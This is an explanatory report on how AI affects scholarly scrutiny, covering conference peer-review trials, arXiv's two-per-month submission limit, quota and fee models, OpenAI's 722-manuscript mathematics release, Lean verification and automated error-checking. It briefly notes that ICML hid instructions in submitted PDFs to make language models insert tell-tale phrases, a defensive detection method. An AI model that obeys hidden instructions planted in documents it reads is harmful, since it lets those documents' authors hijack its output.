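A reviewer can read a paper closely and have a chatbot turn rough notes into prose, so a flagged review may still be useful. ICLR allowed AI help if reviewers disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. Its organisers ran two detectors, told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-generated, and left them to judge the quality. In 2026, ICML hid instructions in the submitted PDFs that would make a language model insert particular phrases into a review, according to *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience*. If a person confirmed that a reviewer had broken the rules on AI use, the conference rejected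 that reviewer's own papers.

The risk is greatest when a reviewer lets the model decide. Verma and colleagues asked six OpenAI models to review 137 manuscripts from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, using the reviewer guidelines of the association that ran it. Four models accepted nearly every paper. The other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds, while the conference had accepted fewer than a quarter. The researchers did not tell the models how selective to be, and newer models may be stricter. Still, a reviewer who copied such a verdict in 2025 would have made acceptance more likely without checking the paper.

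### AI help that organisers control

Conferences have also tried giving AI a defined role. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues randomly selected more than 20,000 reviews for automated feedback on vague comments, misunderstandings of the paper and rude remarks. Reviewers could ignore it. About 27% of those who received feedback revised their reviews, which became 80 words longer on average. Researchers who did not know which version they were reading judged the revised reviews more informative. Because the feedback was randomly assigned, the trial is good evidence that it changes how reviewers write, but the trial did not measure whether they found more errors.

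*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that wrote one clearly labelled review for each of 22,977 papers at AAAI-26, in less than a day and for under a dollar per paper. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in separate steps. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for related work, and it criticised and revised its drafts. The AI reviews supplemented the human reviews and contained no scores or recommendations, which avoids the generous verdicts Verma found.

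Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses. On a scale from −2 to 2, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors. They also considered the AI reviews more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49% that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review changed their evaluation of the paper. Participation was voluntary, and the most enthusiastic group was authors, who are not neutral judges of reviews of their own papers.

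A test with planted errors is more informative about scrutiny. Biswas and colleagues used a language model to insert 783 flaws into AAAI-25 papers, one at a time, and had another model judge whether the reviews identified them. The table shows the share of flaws that the AAAI-26 system and a single prompt asking for a review each caught.

| Type of flaw | Single prompt | AAAI-26 system |
|---|---|---|
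| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All | 43% | 64% |

Reviewers in the *BMJ* trials caught about 30% of major errors, but the comparison is biased in the AI's favor. The medical papers had nine major errors each, so a reviewer could stop after finding a few, and no human reviewed the altered AAAI papers. Flaws invented by a language model may also be easier for another language model to spot than researchers' real mistakes. The detection rates also don't count false alarms, which take up reviewers' time. The test is still good evidence that the system's design matters, because the single prompt missed many flaws that the full system caught.

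An AI review adds most to scrutiny if people still form their own opinions. AAAI-26 put AI reviews alongside the human ones in the first phase. For AAAI-27, reviewers will see the AI reviews only after submitting their own, so they cannot simply adopt the AI's list of faults.

NeurIPS designed an experiment for its 2026 conference to compare reviews written with and without AI assistance. Volunteers review each paper under one of three randomly assigned conditions: no assistance, a chatbot they can use as they like, or a chatbot with structured guidance. Area chairs then rate the reviews without knowing the condition. Random assignment should separate the effect of the tool from the habits of people who choose to use it, at least among reviewers and authors who consent. However, area chairs can miss the same mistakes as reviewers, so planting known errors in some papers would better test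 whether AI-assisted reviewers catch more of them.

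## arXiv and its limit of two submissions a month

AI conferences can require authors to review each other's papers, but arXiv, the world's largest preprint server, has no peer reviewers. Researchers post papers there for free, often before a journal or conference has reviewed them. Volunteer moderators with advanced degrees in their fields look at each submission before it appears.

Moderators check that a paper is in the right subject category, that it reports original research, and that its authors prepared it with reasonable care. They can decline a course project, a research proposal or a paper that looks plagiarised. Unlike peer reviewers, they do not try to establish whether the results are correct, and they give authors no feedback. Moderation therefore adds little to coverage, but it spares readers some worthless papers.

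AI makes even this limited screening harder. Paul Ginsparg, who co-founded arXiv, says moderators often cannot recognise a worthless AI-written paper from its abstract, or even by skimming the full text.

### How fast submissions have grown

The first three figures in the table come from arXiv's announcement of the limit, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The last comes from *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

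| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026 | 42,152 |

Submissions grew by about 10% a year between 2016 and 2024, and by about 40% a year over the next two years. Most of the recent growth came in 2026. Achim gives annual totals of 248,823 for 2024 and 284,486 for 2025, an increase of only 14%. Submissions in September 2026 were 70% above the monthly average for 2025.

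September's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or about one for every 4.5 papers. If moderators had no more hours available than in 2024, their time per submission fell by half. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the limit, reports that submissions to the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over the same two years, so time per submission probably fell further for some moderators.

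### The rules before the limit

arXiv had already tried several narrower measures. Since 2024 it has allowed each submitter only three active submissions at a time, presumably meaning papers still awaiting a decision.

In autumn 2025 arXiv stopped accepting survey articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes arXiv's explanation that language models make papers without new results especially quick to write. The Decoder reports that surveys and position papers had never been an official content type, but that moderators used to let some through. The rule saves moderators work by relying on journal and conference reviewers, who are also short of time.

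In January 2026, arXiv began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, Gault (2026) reports. Previously, an academic e-mail address was enough. arXiv also now requires a full English version of every paper. Physics Today attributes that change to growth in submissions and the availability of good free translation software.

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, an arXiv moderator and chair of its editorial advisory council, announced one-year bans for authors who submit unchecked AI text. The ban applies to every listed author, but only if the paper contains incontrovertible evidence of this, such as invented references or a chatbot's leftover remarks to its user. Moderators can defend a ban based on such evidence, but authors can avoid one by deleting the remarks and checking the references, even if the research is worthless. In Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors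 Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026), a commentator named Richardson also doubts that arXiv's staff can enforce such rules on so many papers.

The limit of two new submissions per calendar month took effect on 1 October 2026. Until then, moderators slowed down unusually prolific submitters at their own discretion. According to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, the limit covers all subject categories together. Rejected papers count towards it, but papers submitted by a co-author do not.

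### Why the total can keep rising

The total depends on how many people submit as well as how many papers each person sends. About 20,200 people could have sent September's 40,363 submissions without exceeding the limit of two each. Li and colleagues counted roughly 309,000 people who posted a computer-science preprint in 2025. If each submitted two papers a month, arXiv would receive about 618,000 a month, or 15 times September's total.

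Most people submit rarely, so the limit does not affect them. Suppose 1,000 people submit in a given month, of whom 850 send one paper, 100 send two and 50 send five.

| Situation | Submissions |
|---|---|
| No limit | 1,300 |
| Limit of two each | 1,150 |
| Limit of two, but co-authors submit half of the excess papers | 1,225 |
| Limit of two, and 20% more people submit | 1,380 |

The limit removes 150 papers, or 12%. Co-authors can submit many of those instead, and telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to do so. Growth in the number of submitters can more than offset the rest. The limit delays some papers without preventing them, because an author with three papers ready in October can post the third in November. Only people who would otherwise submit more than 24 papers a year have to leave any out.

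October's total is consistent with this. Submissions rose by 4.4% from September, slightly more than the average monthly growth of about 3.7% between the middle of 2025 and September 2026. Authors had little chance to rush papers in beforehand, since arXiv announced the limit on the day it took effect. But one month of data is not conclusive. If October is normally much busier than September, the limit may have held submissions down.

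Even if total submissions keep rising, the limit may help moderators. Suppose that papers from the 50 heaviest submitters in the example take three times as long to moderate as other papers. Without a limit, those 250 papers take as much time as 750 ordinary ones, and all 1,300 submissions take as much as 1,800. If the limit is in place and nobody works around it, the moderation time falls to the equivalent of 1,350 ordinary papers. That saves moderators 25% of their time, while submissions fall by only 12%. To judge the limit, arXiv would need to track moderators' hours and the delays authors face as well as the number of papers.

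### The dispute over the limit

arXiv's case rests mainly on fairness. Gault quotes a statement by Dietterich that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time. Other authors' papers can wait days or weeks as a result. Boboris adds that writing a paper used to take long enough to restrain most people, and that AI has removed this restraint. arXiv calls the limit a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. It also hopes that authors will submit only their best work.

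Avasthi objects that the amount of science entering the record each month now depends on how much time volunteers have rather than on how much science people are doing. Researchers whose AI agents run analyses overnight may get from one question to the next in days, and they reach the limit first. Avasthi argues that if a small share of authors causes the problem, arXiv should act against those authors. The announcement also gives no conditions for lifting the limit.

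The objection that the limit restricts honest researchers is strongest for people who work alone. Avasthi's examples include a laboratory with three papers from two years of work and a student posting thesis chapters. The laboratory can have different members submit, as arXiv suggests, but a student with no co-author must wait. A paper mill can also rotate submitters, so the rule restricts an honest person working alone more than an organised group of cheats. Prolific authors also told Times Higher Education that there are good explanations for their output.

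Counting rejected papers toward the limit is harsh when a moderator makes a mistake, because the author loses half of a month's allowance. But it makes sense as a way to protect moderators' time, since a rejected paper takes them at least as long as an accepted one. If rejections didn't count, somebody could submit 20 weak papers a month in the hope that two would get through. However, withdrawing a paper before arXiv announces it doesn't use up a submission, and Avasthi thinks this will lead authors to censor themselves.

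Avasthi and arXiv also disagree about what a preprint server is for. arXiv complains of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who divide one study into several papers. Avasthi wants researchers to share small pieces of unfinished work, such as a negative result or a single figure with its data, because another laboratory may be able to use them. Small papers may also be easier to check, but each one needs its own moderation, and readers have to find and assess more of them. Avasthi would rather have software check submissions and give priority to those with traceable data and code.

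### What a quota can do besides reduce volume

Several journals and conferences have also introduced quotas, many of them stricter than arXiv's. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, reports that the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* will limit every listed author to three submissions a year from January 2027, and that *The Accounting Review* allows eight first-round submissions in any 24 months. Counting papers against every author prevents co-authors from taking turns submitting, but it can discourage collaboration, because joining a project uses up part of each person's allowance.

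Lawford's economic model shows how a quota could improve the papers that authors submit. Each author has M papers and may submit K of them, so the author picks the K best. If the papers' values are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the average value of those submitted is

1 − (K + 1) / (2(M + 1)).

With a quota of two, the average is 0.70 for an author with four papers and 0.86 for one with ten. AI can therefore give authors more papers to choose from without adding to the reviewers' work.

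This result depends on authors ranking their own papers correctly, but not on their knowing how good each paper is. Authors tend to be overconfident about that. Lawford cites a survey at a computer-science conference in which the median author predicted a 70% chance of acceptance, while the actual rate was about 25%. Authors seem better at comparing their own papers. At ICML, their rankings predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. But authors may not know which of their papers contains an error, and readers can't tell from citations either. If authors were only guessing when they ranked their papers, a quota would reduce volume without improving the selection.

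### Fees compared with quotas

A submission fee gives authors more flexibility, because someone with five excellent papers can pay to submit all five, while someone with none can choose not to submit. But the same fee deters some people much more than others. The table shows the results of Lawford's formulas for authors who each have ten papers, when reviewers can handle an average of two per author.

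| Rule | Who submits | Average value of submitted papers |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Everyone, ten papers each | 0.50 |
| Quota of two | Everyone, two each | 0.86 |
| Fee that deters everyone equally | Everyone, two each on average | 0.90 |
| Fee that deters half the authors twice as much | Only the other half, four each on average | 0.80 |

In the last row, the fee that keeps submissions within the reviewers' capacity is so high that half of the authors submit nothing, and the others submit additional, weaker papers in their place. The quota can outperform the fee even when authors differ less than this. In a simple version of the model with ten papers and a quota of two, it does so once the standard deviation of authors' sensitivity to the fee exceeds about 15% of the mean. Researchers' budgets almost certainly vary by more than that.

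The comparison assumes that all authors have the same number of papers, and the table also assumes that their papers are equally good on average. If the authors least deterred by a fee also tend to have the best papers, the fee does better. The fee completely excludes authors only if papers' values have an upper limit, since otherwise even an author who finds the fee painful might occasionally have a paper worth paying for. The model also fixes the number of authors. Neither a quota nor a fee directly controls how many people submit, so arXiv's total can keep rising.

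In *The Price of Submission*, Fourie (2026) asks what happens to papers that a submission fee turns away. Of the 500 economics journals Fourie examined in July 2026, 113 charged for submission, including 68% of the top 50 but only 2% of the bottom 50. The median fee was $143. An author who finds a leading journal too expensive can submit to a cheaper one, which then has to find reviewers. A fee reduces the total amount of reviewing only if authors give up, try fewer journals or move to journals that use fewer reviews per paper.

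The fees can save a lot of reviewing if rejected authors give up. In Fourie's model, a paper can go to at most five journals. If half of rejected authors try again each time, a paper goes to 1.94 journals on average. If all of them try again, it goes to five. The calculation assumes that every journal rejects the paper and that the chance of trying again stays the same after each rejection. Nobody has good data on where rejected papers go, so Fourie does not estimate how much reviewing the fees save in practice.

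Fees do better in other models. Lopez-Lira and Seyfi, in *One Prompt, One Paper* (2026), find that optimal fees can prevent the losses from a surge of AI-assisted submissions, according to Achim's summary. To set those fees, journals would need to know how authors respond to different prices. Achim finds that fees based on a project's scope can also discourage weaker researchers from imitating stronger ones. In Achim's example, there are only two types of researcher, the editor can see a project's scope without effort, and research takes little enough effort to produce.

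Atasu's *AI and Publication Commons* (2026) proposes charging extra for AI use and paying reviewers. In the model, this combination gives the best possible outcome if the journal can observe who used AI. That condition is hard to meet, because text detectors cannot detect whether AI helped with the analysis. If AI use is hidden, Atasu suggests a separate track in which AI helps with the reviewing. This recovers much of the lost quality if authors who used AI see the right difference in value between the tracks and so choose the separate one voluntarily, perhaps because they prefer less accurate reviews.

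Fees would be harder to justify at arXiv, which exists to share research quickly and freely. A $10 fee would have raised about $400,000 in September 2026 if it had deterred nobody, and arXiv could have used the money to pay moderators. But the fee would deter some researchers with little funding, and papers that arXiv turned away could appear on other servers. These models are about journals, where acceptance itself is valuable. arXiv offers a quick way to make a paper public, so authors may respond differently to its fees and limits.

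### Paying reviewers with money or credits

Fee income can pay for reviews, but it has to cover several reports for each paper reviewed. If a journal charges $143 per submission, sends half of its submissions to reviewers and gets three reports on each of those, it averages 1.5 reports per submission and has about $95 for each report. At the six hours per review that Aczel and colleagues assumed, that comes to $16 an hour. Fourie points out that such payments add reviewing capacity only if people respond by reviewing more. Only ten of the 500 economics journals reported paying reviewers in some form.

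*Paying for Publication with Peer Review* (Ozer, 2026) describes a journal where each completed review earns one credit and each submission uses one. In a computer simulation, the journal's community grew from 40 members to about 330 and submitted about 603 papers. The median wait for a full set of reviewers was seven days.

However, each paper in this system needs three reviews, and its author has to write only one to submit it. The 603 papers would need about 1,800 reviews, but their authors would have to write only about 600. The other 1,200 must come from members who earn credits for reviewing and do not use them. The system could get enough reviews by requiring three credits per paper, but then a researcher who writes four papers a year would have to write 12 reviews.

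## OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts in one day

On 6 October 2026, five days after arXiv's limit took effect, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on the code-sharing site GitHub. One person would need 30 years to post that many to arXiv under the new limit. An internal OpenAI model produced the manuscripts, which address 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's count, the manuscripts fully solve 63% of those problems and settle special cases of another 27%. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9% of them.

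Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that a typical result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. Some of the manuscripts run to 200 pages. Paying a specialist $50 an hour to spend 20 hours reading one would cost $1,000, the same as the upper estimate for producing a typical result.

According to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), none of the manuscripts solved a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize. The best-known result came close to solving one, the Riemann hypothesis, which is that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function have real part 1/2. These zeros determine the spacing of the prime numbers. OpenAI's manuscript proved that none has a real part above 7/8, whereas earlier mathematicians had excluded only a narrowing sliver.

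For 300 manuscripts, OpenAI also supplied a proof of the main result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) puts that at 42% of the 719 manuscripts left after three withdrawals. All ten results in a smaller release that August had Lean proofs, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The other 419 manuscripts in the October release had no Lean proof of their main result. If each took a specialist two weeks to check, one person would need more than 16 years to check them all.

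OpenAI released the manuscripts before people had verified or even understood them all. *OpenAI一次性发布700篇数学论文* (王, 2026) reports that an advisory group of mathematicians had recommended this. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London agreed, because mathematicians would otherwise waste effort on theorems that already had proofs. His argument is strong for the results with Lean proofs, but for the others, researchers had to decide whether to abandon their own work because of a proof that might contain a mistake.

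### One sign error and three withdrawals

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day of releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). One contained a sign error, a plus in place of a minus or the reverse, which can ruin a proof because two terms that should cancel may add up instead. The error invalidated an argument in that manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI posted an explanation of the gap with each manuscript. It is unclear who found the error or how.

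Other manuscripts in the release also depend on one another. One answers Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions by arguing that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues note that this proof relies on two other new results from the release. According to *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026), a survey of 38 of the 372 problems, one of those results relies on an unrefereed paper from August 2026. If each of the four papers independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all four were right would be 81%.

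OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts in the first few days. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and an updated citation, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026). A spokesperson said OpenAI would fix errors where it could and otherwise withdraw the paper. *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026), a paper on the zeta result, counts 12 corrections instead of 14. The latest outside counts date from mid-October.

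The withdrawals and repairs affected 17 manuscripts, or 2.4% of the release. This counts only manuscripts in which somebody had found something to fix, and closer checking has since found more mistakes in OpenAI's work. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system that referees mathematics papers, found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems. One was about Kakeya sets (sets containing a line segment in every direction) in four dimensions, a topic the October release also covers. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions still held after revision. These preprints are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to calculate an error rate for the release. They do suggest that 2.4% is far too low for mistakes of any kind, though perhaps not for mistakes that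 invalidate a result.

AI readers also miss errors. In another case from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, a language model repaired an AI-assisted proof in which OSVerify had found a major error. Three more reviews by OpenAI's models found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then caught another error that broke the proof.

### Who has read the manuscripts

No one seems to have counted how many manuscripts specialists have read, formalised for themselves or built on. The first reactions suggest slow progress. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Henry Wilton, who cared about at least 13 of the problems, had not yet looked at any in detail and expected the proofs to take months to check and digest. Wilton also found that the write-ups varied wildly in quality. theHigherGeometer quotes the mathematician Melissa Lee as saying that a senior colleague tried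 to read the manuscript on a favourite problem and found it unintelligible. *Primes between 8th powers?* calls most of the manuscripts unreadable and fit for automatic desk rejection at a journal. Desk rejection would have spared reviewers a lot of work, but it would also have turned away correct theorems because of how the model wrote them up.

The limited evidence suggests that the famous problems received most of the attention. Within days of the release, someone outside OpenAI reran the Lean check of the zeta result, and a follow-up paper appeared. Xie chose problems for their prominence and did not systematically examine manuscripts that improve known bounds. Even for the chosen 38, an AI system did the first reading, and a later review checked the theorem statements but only some of the supporting arguments.

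Xie also built on one of the manuscripts, which proves a lower bound on the size of certain three-layer logic circuits. Xie used one of its lemmas to obtain a bound for any fixed number of layers from three up. The lemma was used within weeks of publication, but this is weak evidence that it is right, because a false lemma can easily lead to a plausible new theorem.

A journal editor looks for reviewers even when a paper is obscure. Nobody has that job for the GitHub repository that holds OpenAI's manuscripts, and Wilton complains that OpenAI's decision not to submit them to journals makes them impossible for mathematicians to digest. Readers start with what they know. Xiaolei Wu went straight to the group theory results, and Roman Sauer noticed one of his favourite techniques in the solutions to two very different problems. A manuscript that slightly improves a little-known bound may not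 attract a reader this way.

### What Lean guarantees

Formal verification means checking a proof by computer. The author writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof as code in a language such as Lean. When Lean compiles the file, a small core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic and from results Lean has already checked. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that a proof which passes is guaranteed to establish its statement, so nobody needs to read it. A sign error like the one that invalidated the three manuscripts would stop the file from compiling.

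An author who leaves a gap in a Lean proof has to mark it. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) describes how typing the word "sorry" in place of a missing argument lets work continue on the rest of the proof. A simple search can find the word later. Some AI systems write two files, one with the statement of the problem and one with the proof. An appendix to *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields* (2026) describes this arrangement for AxiomProver, a system that translates mathematics into Lean. A "sorry" in the statement file is harmless because it only marks where the proof belongs, but one in the proof file means that the proof is unfinished.

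Writing the code used to take the most work. Buzzard began formalising Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024 with a grant lasting several years. In 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, completed the project in eleven days, producing about 14 million lines of Lean, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50*. A person reading 1,000 lines an hour would need 14,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, to read it all. A computer can check the code without human labour and repeat the check for anyone who doubts it. Once AI can write the code too, people only have to read the statement and its definitions for each proof. For the zeta result, the statement is nine lines long, while the manuscript is 199 pages.

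An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026, written as Lean code. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes how two organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified it. They used two independent tools to compare the theorem with Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis, then ran the proof through Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers to guard against a bug in any one program. Two of the checkers come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof. Nobody had yet written out the whole argument for human readers. One early 265-page guide left 13 of the steps it needed unproved.

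### What people still have to judge

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody has to judge whether that statement expresses the original problem. Suppose a translator formalises a claim about all networks with two properties, but an error in a definition means that no network can have both. The formal claim is then true because it applies to nothing, and Lean will accept a proof of it. *Primes between 8th powers?* raises this concern about the October release, citing evidence that automatic translation into Lean is sometimes unreliable.

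On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements match the original problems. They saw little room for error in the zeta result because its nine lines use Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function. Xie's survey of the files as of 11 October covers 38 problems and labels 19 as having a Lean proof of the main result. It lists 17 of those 19 statements as faithful. Of the other two, one was inspected only in part and one not at all. These judgments come largely from AI readings, but a mathematician can check each one by reading a short file.

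People also have to check which result the Lean proof covers. The table gives four examples from Xie's survey.

| Problem | Lean proof supplied | What readers must check |
|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture (how hard it is to find approximate solutions) | 475 files, covering the full conjecture | The statement |
| Ionization conjecture (how many extra electrons an atom can hold) | 1,035 files, covering only companion results | The proof of the main result |
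| Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions | None | The proof and the manuscripts it relies on |
| Kervaire invariant at the prime three (a problem in topology) | None | About 1,700 lines of calculation |

The manuscript on the ionization conjecture comes with more Lean files than the one on the Unique Games Conjecture, but its main result has no Lean proof. The number of Lean files is therefore a poor guide to which papers to trust. The topology manuscript is a particularly good candidate for formal verification because several of its calculations leave a factor unspecified, although a later step depends on the sign, and the release includes no code for repeating the calculations.

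Checking a proof in Lean cannot show whether the result is new. Xie found that several manuscripts failed to cite their closest predecessors. For example, the manuscript on the number of steps needed to multiply large matrices does not cite a 2026 paper by Alman and Li. The manuscripts also can't be counted as 722 separate discoveries, because nine closely related ones deal with a single problem about building a computer out of flowing liquid.

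Understanding a proof takes longer than checking it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 solutions could use them for many new things, including practical ones. A Lean file may not help much with understanding. The L = BPL proof, which shows that randomness adds no power to computations with very little memory, has obfuscated names in its code, so readers can't easily follow it even though the kernel can check it. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) argues for formalisations that explain each step, and notes that many AI-generated repositories have no clear place in the mathematical literature.

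### Why an empirical paper has no such certificate

Unlike a Lean file, which contains everything its theorem depends on, an empirical paper depends on events that happened elsewhere. Suppose a trial reports that 40 of 100 patients recovered with a new drug and 30 of 100 with an old one. Software can confirm from the paper that the difference is ten percentage points, but not that the patients existed, that the researchers assigned them at random or that nurses recorded the outcomes correctly.

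Researchers have automated some checks. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a system in which language models extract numerical claims from a paper and Python code tests them, for example by adding up the rows of a table or comparing the abstract with the main text. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tests AI agents that recompute a paper's numbers from its data and code. These checks can catch errors like the relative risk misreported as 1.70 instead of 1.07, but a paper based on fabricated data can still pass because its numbers would match that data.

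Some work combines mathematics with empirical assumptions. Lean could verify Lawford's formula for the effect of a submission quota, but not its assumption that authors can rank their own papers correctly.

Easy formal checking therefore helps mathematics much more than it helps medicine or psychology. Anyone with a computer can recheck a Lean proof. Replicating a trial requires new patients, and if the original trial followed its patients for two years, the replication will take at least that long.

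## AI systems that search published papers for errors

Most papers will never come with a Lean proof, but AI systems can still check them for mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that costs less than $0.50 per paper. At $0.50 each, checking all 40,363 papers submitted to arXiv in September 2026 would have cost about $20,000, and checking the 2.82 million journal articles of 2022 about $1.4 million.

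Automated error checking is the strongest reason to expect that AI will raise scrutiny per paper. Reviewers read a paper around the time it is published, and later readers concentrate on famous work. An AI system can check every paper, including old ones that nobody has read in years, and anyone can repeat the check when a better model comes out. The share of papers checked could approach 100%, even in fields where editors struggle to find reviewers. How much scrutiny this would add depends on what share of the errors the checks catch and what people do with the results.

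### Counterexamples to theorems on arXiv

In October 2026 MathArena, a project that tests AI systems on mathematics, published the results of a search for errors in arXiv papers. Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, summarises it in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). The researchers asked GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, to extract each paper's main theorems and look for counterexamples, specific cases in which a theorem fails. They then had each counterexample verified and classified by severity.

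| Result | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case (the intention is clear but the wording leaves a gap) | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The last row represents 39 papers in the first period and two in the second. If the rate had stayed at 6%, a sample of 137 papers would include two or fewer with major errors only about 1% of the time, so the drop is probably real. The size of the drop is very uncertain, though, because two cases in 137 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 5%. The fall in papers with any counterexample, from 64% to 39%, is more certain because it is based on many more papers.

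Gehrunger thinks the likely explanation is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed the errors it found. Another possibility is that AI wrote part of the newer work and models have more trouble finding errors in AI-generated arguments, in which case the errors remain and have become harder to detect.

The table fits the first explanation somewhat better. The share of papers with major errors fell by 75%, compared with 47% for minor errors and 22% for edge cases. An author who receives a list of problems will probably fix a false theorem but may leave a harmless gap in the wording. There is no obvious reason why a blind spot for AI-written arguments would hide major errors more than trivial ones. But this comparison also depends on the two major errors in the later sample.

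There is also direct evidence that authors fix errors this way. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) describes offering authors an AI review before they submitted to STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, or to ICML. The tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. Among authors who answered a survey, 12% at STOC and 35% at ICML said it had found gaps in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. The survey had fewer than one respondent for every five submissions, and authors whom the tool had helped may have been more likely to reply.

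Disclosed AI use is too rare to account for the whole drop under either explanation. In August and September, a little over a quarter of arXiv papers disclosed using AI. Even if none of those papers had a detectable counterexample and the rest were unchanged, the share with one would have fallen from 64% to about 48%, rather than to 39%. Some authors presumably used AI without mentioning it. GPT-6.1 Sol's training data may also have included corrections to some of the older papers, which would have made their errors easier to find. Planting the same errors in human-written and AI-written proofs, then comparing how many a model catches, would help separate the explanations.

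Searching for counterexamples also misses flawed proofs of true theorems, because a true theorem has no counterexamples.

### Mistakes in accepted AI papers

Bianchi and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to look for errors in 2,500 peer-reviewed papers, drawn at random from the machine-learning conferences ICLR and NeurIPS and the journal TMLR. The model first listed objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text. A second pass removed apparent false alarms and marked mistakes that might change a result or its interpretation. The instructions excluded matters of judgment such as novelty.

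The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Most were small, but it marked at least one as potentially substantive in 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers. In one 2020 ICLR paper, a mistake in probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

To measure precision, the share of flags that are correct, the researchers examined all 316 flags on 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. They judged the flags themselves and included only papers where the checker had flagged something substantive, so precision may differ on ordinary papers. Many false alarms came from badly converted PDFs. In one case, the conversion lost a square root sign, and the checker reported a correct formula as wrong.

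The researchers measured recall, the share of real errors that the checker finds, by planting 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them. Recall and precision together give a rough estimate of how many mistakes an accepted paper contains. If 83.2% of the 4.66 flags per paper are right, about 3.9 are real mistakes, and if those are 60% of the total, the paper has about 6.5. Planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the true figure could be quite different.

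The number of flags has grown over time.

| Venue | Flags per paper in the first year studied | Flags per paper in 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 3.8 (2021) | 5.9 | 55% |
| ICLR | 4.1 (2018) | 5.2 | 27% |
| TMLR | 5.0 (2022–2023) | 5.5 | 10% |

The count at NeurIPS also rose when the checker was given only the first ten pages of each paper, which suggests that longer papers don't fully explain the increase. False alarms are harder to rule out because the researchers did not report precision by year, and the checker may misread newer papers more often if they contain more notation. Even if the increase is real, it could mean that authors make more mistakes before review or that reviewers catch fewer. The data end in 2025, so they don't capture any improvement from the more recent practice of running an AI check before posting.

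### Rerunning the analysis

Some errors can be found only by repeating the calculation. Huang (2026), in *Grounded autonomous scrutiny at scale*, gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 111 published papers that use Quantum ESPRESSO, a program for calculating the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. The agent read each paper, planned the calculations, ran them and compared the results with the published ones, usually within two to four hours. It tested 571 numerical claims and matched 75.8% of them to within 5%.

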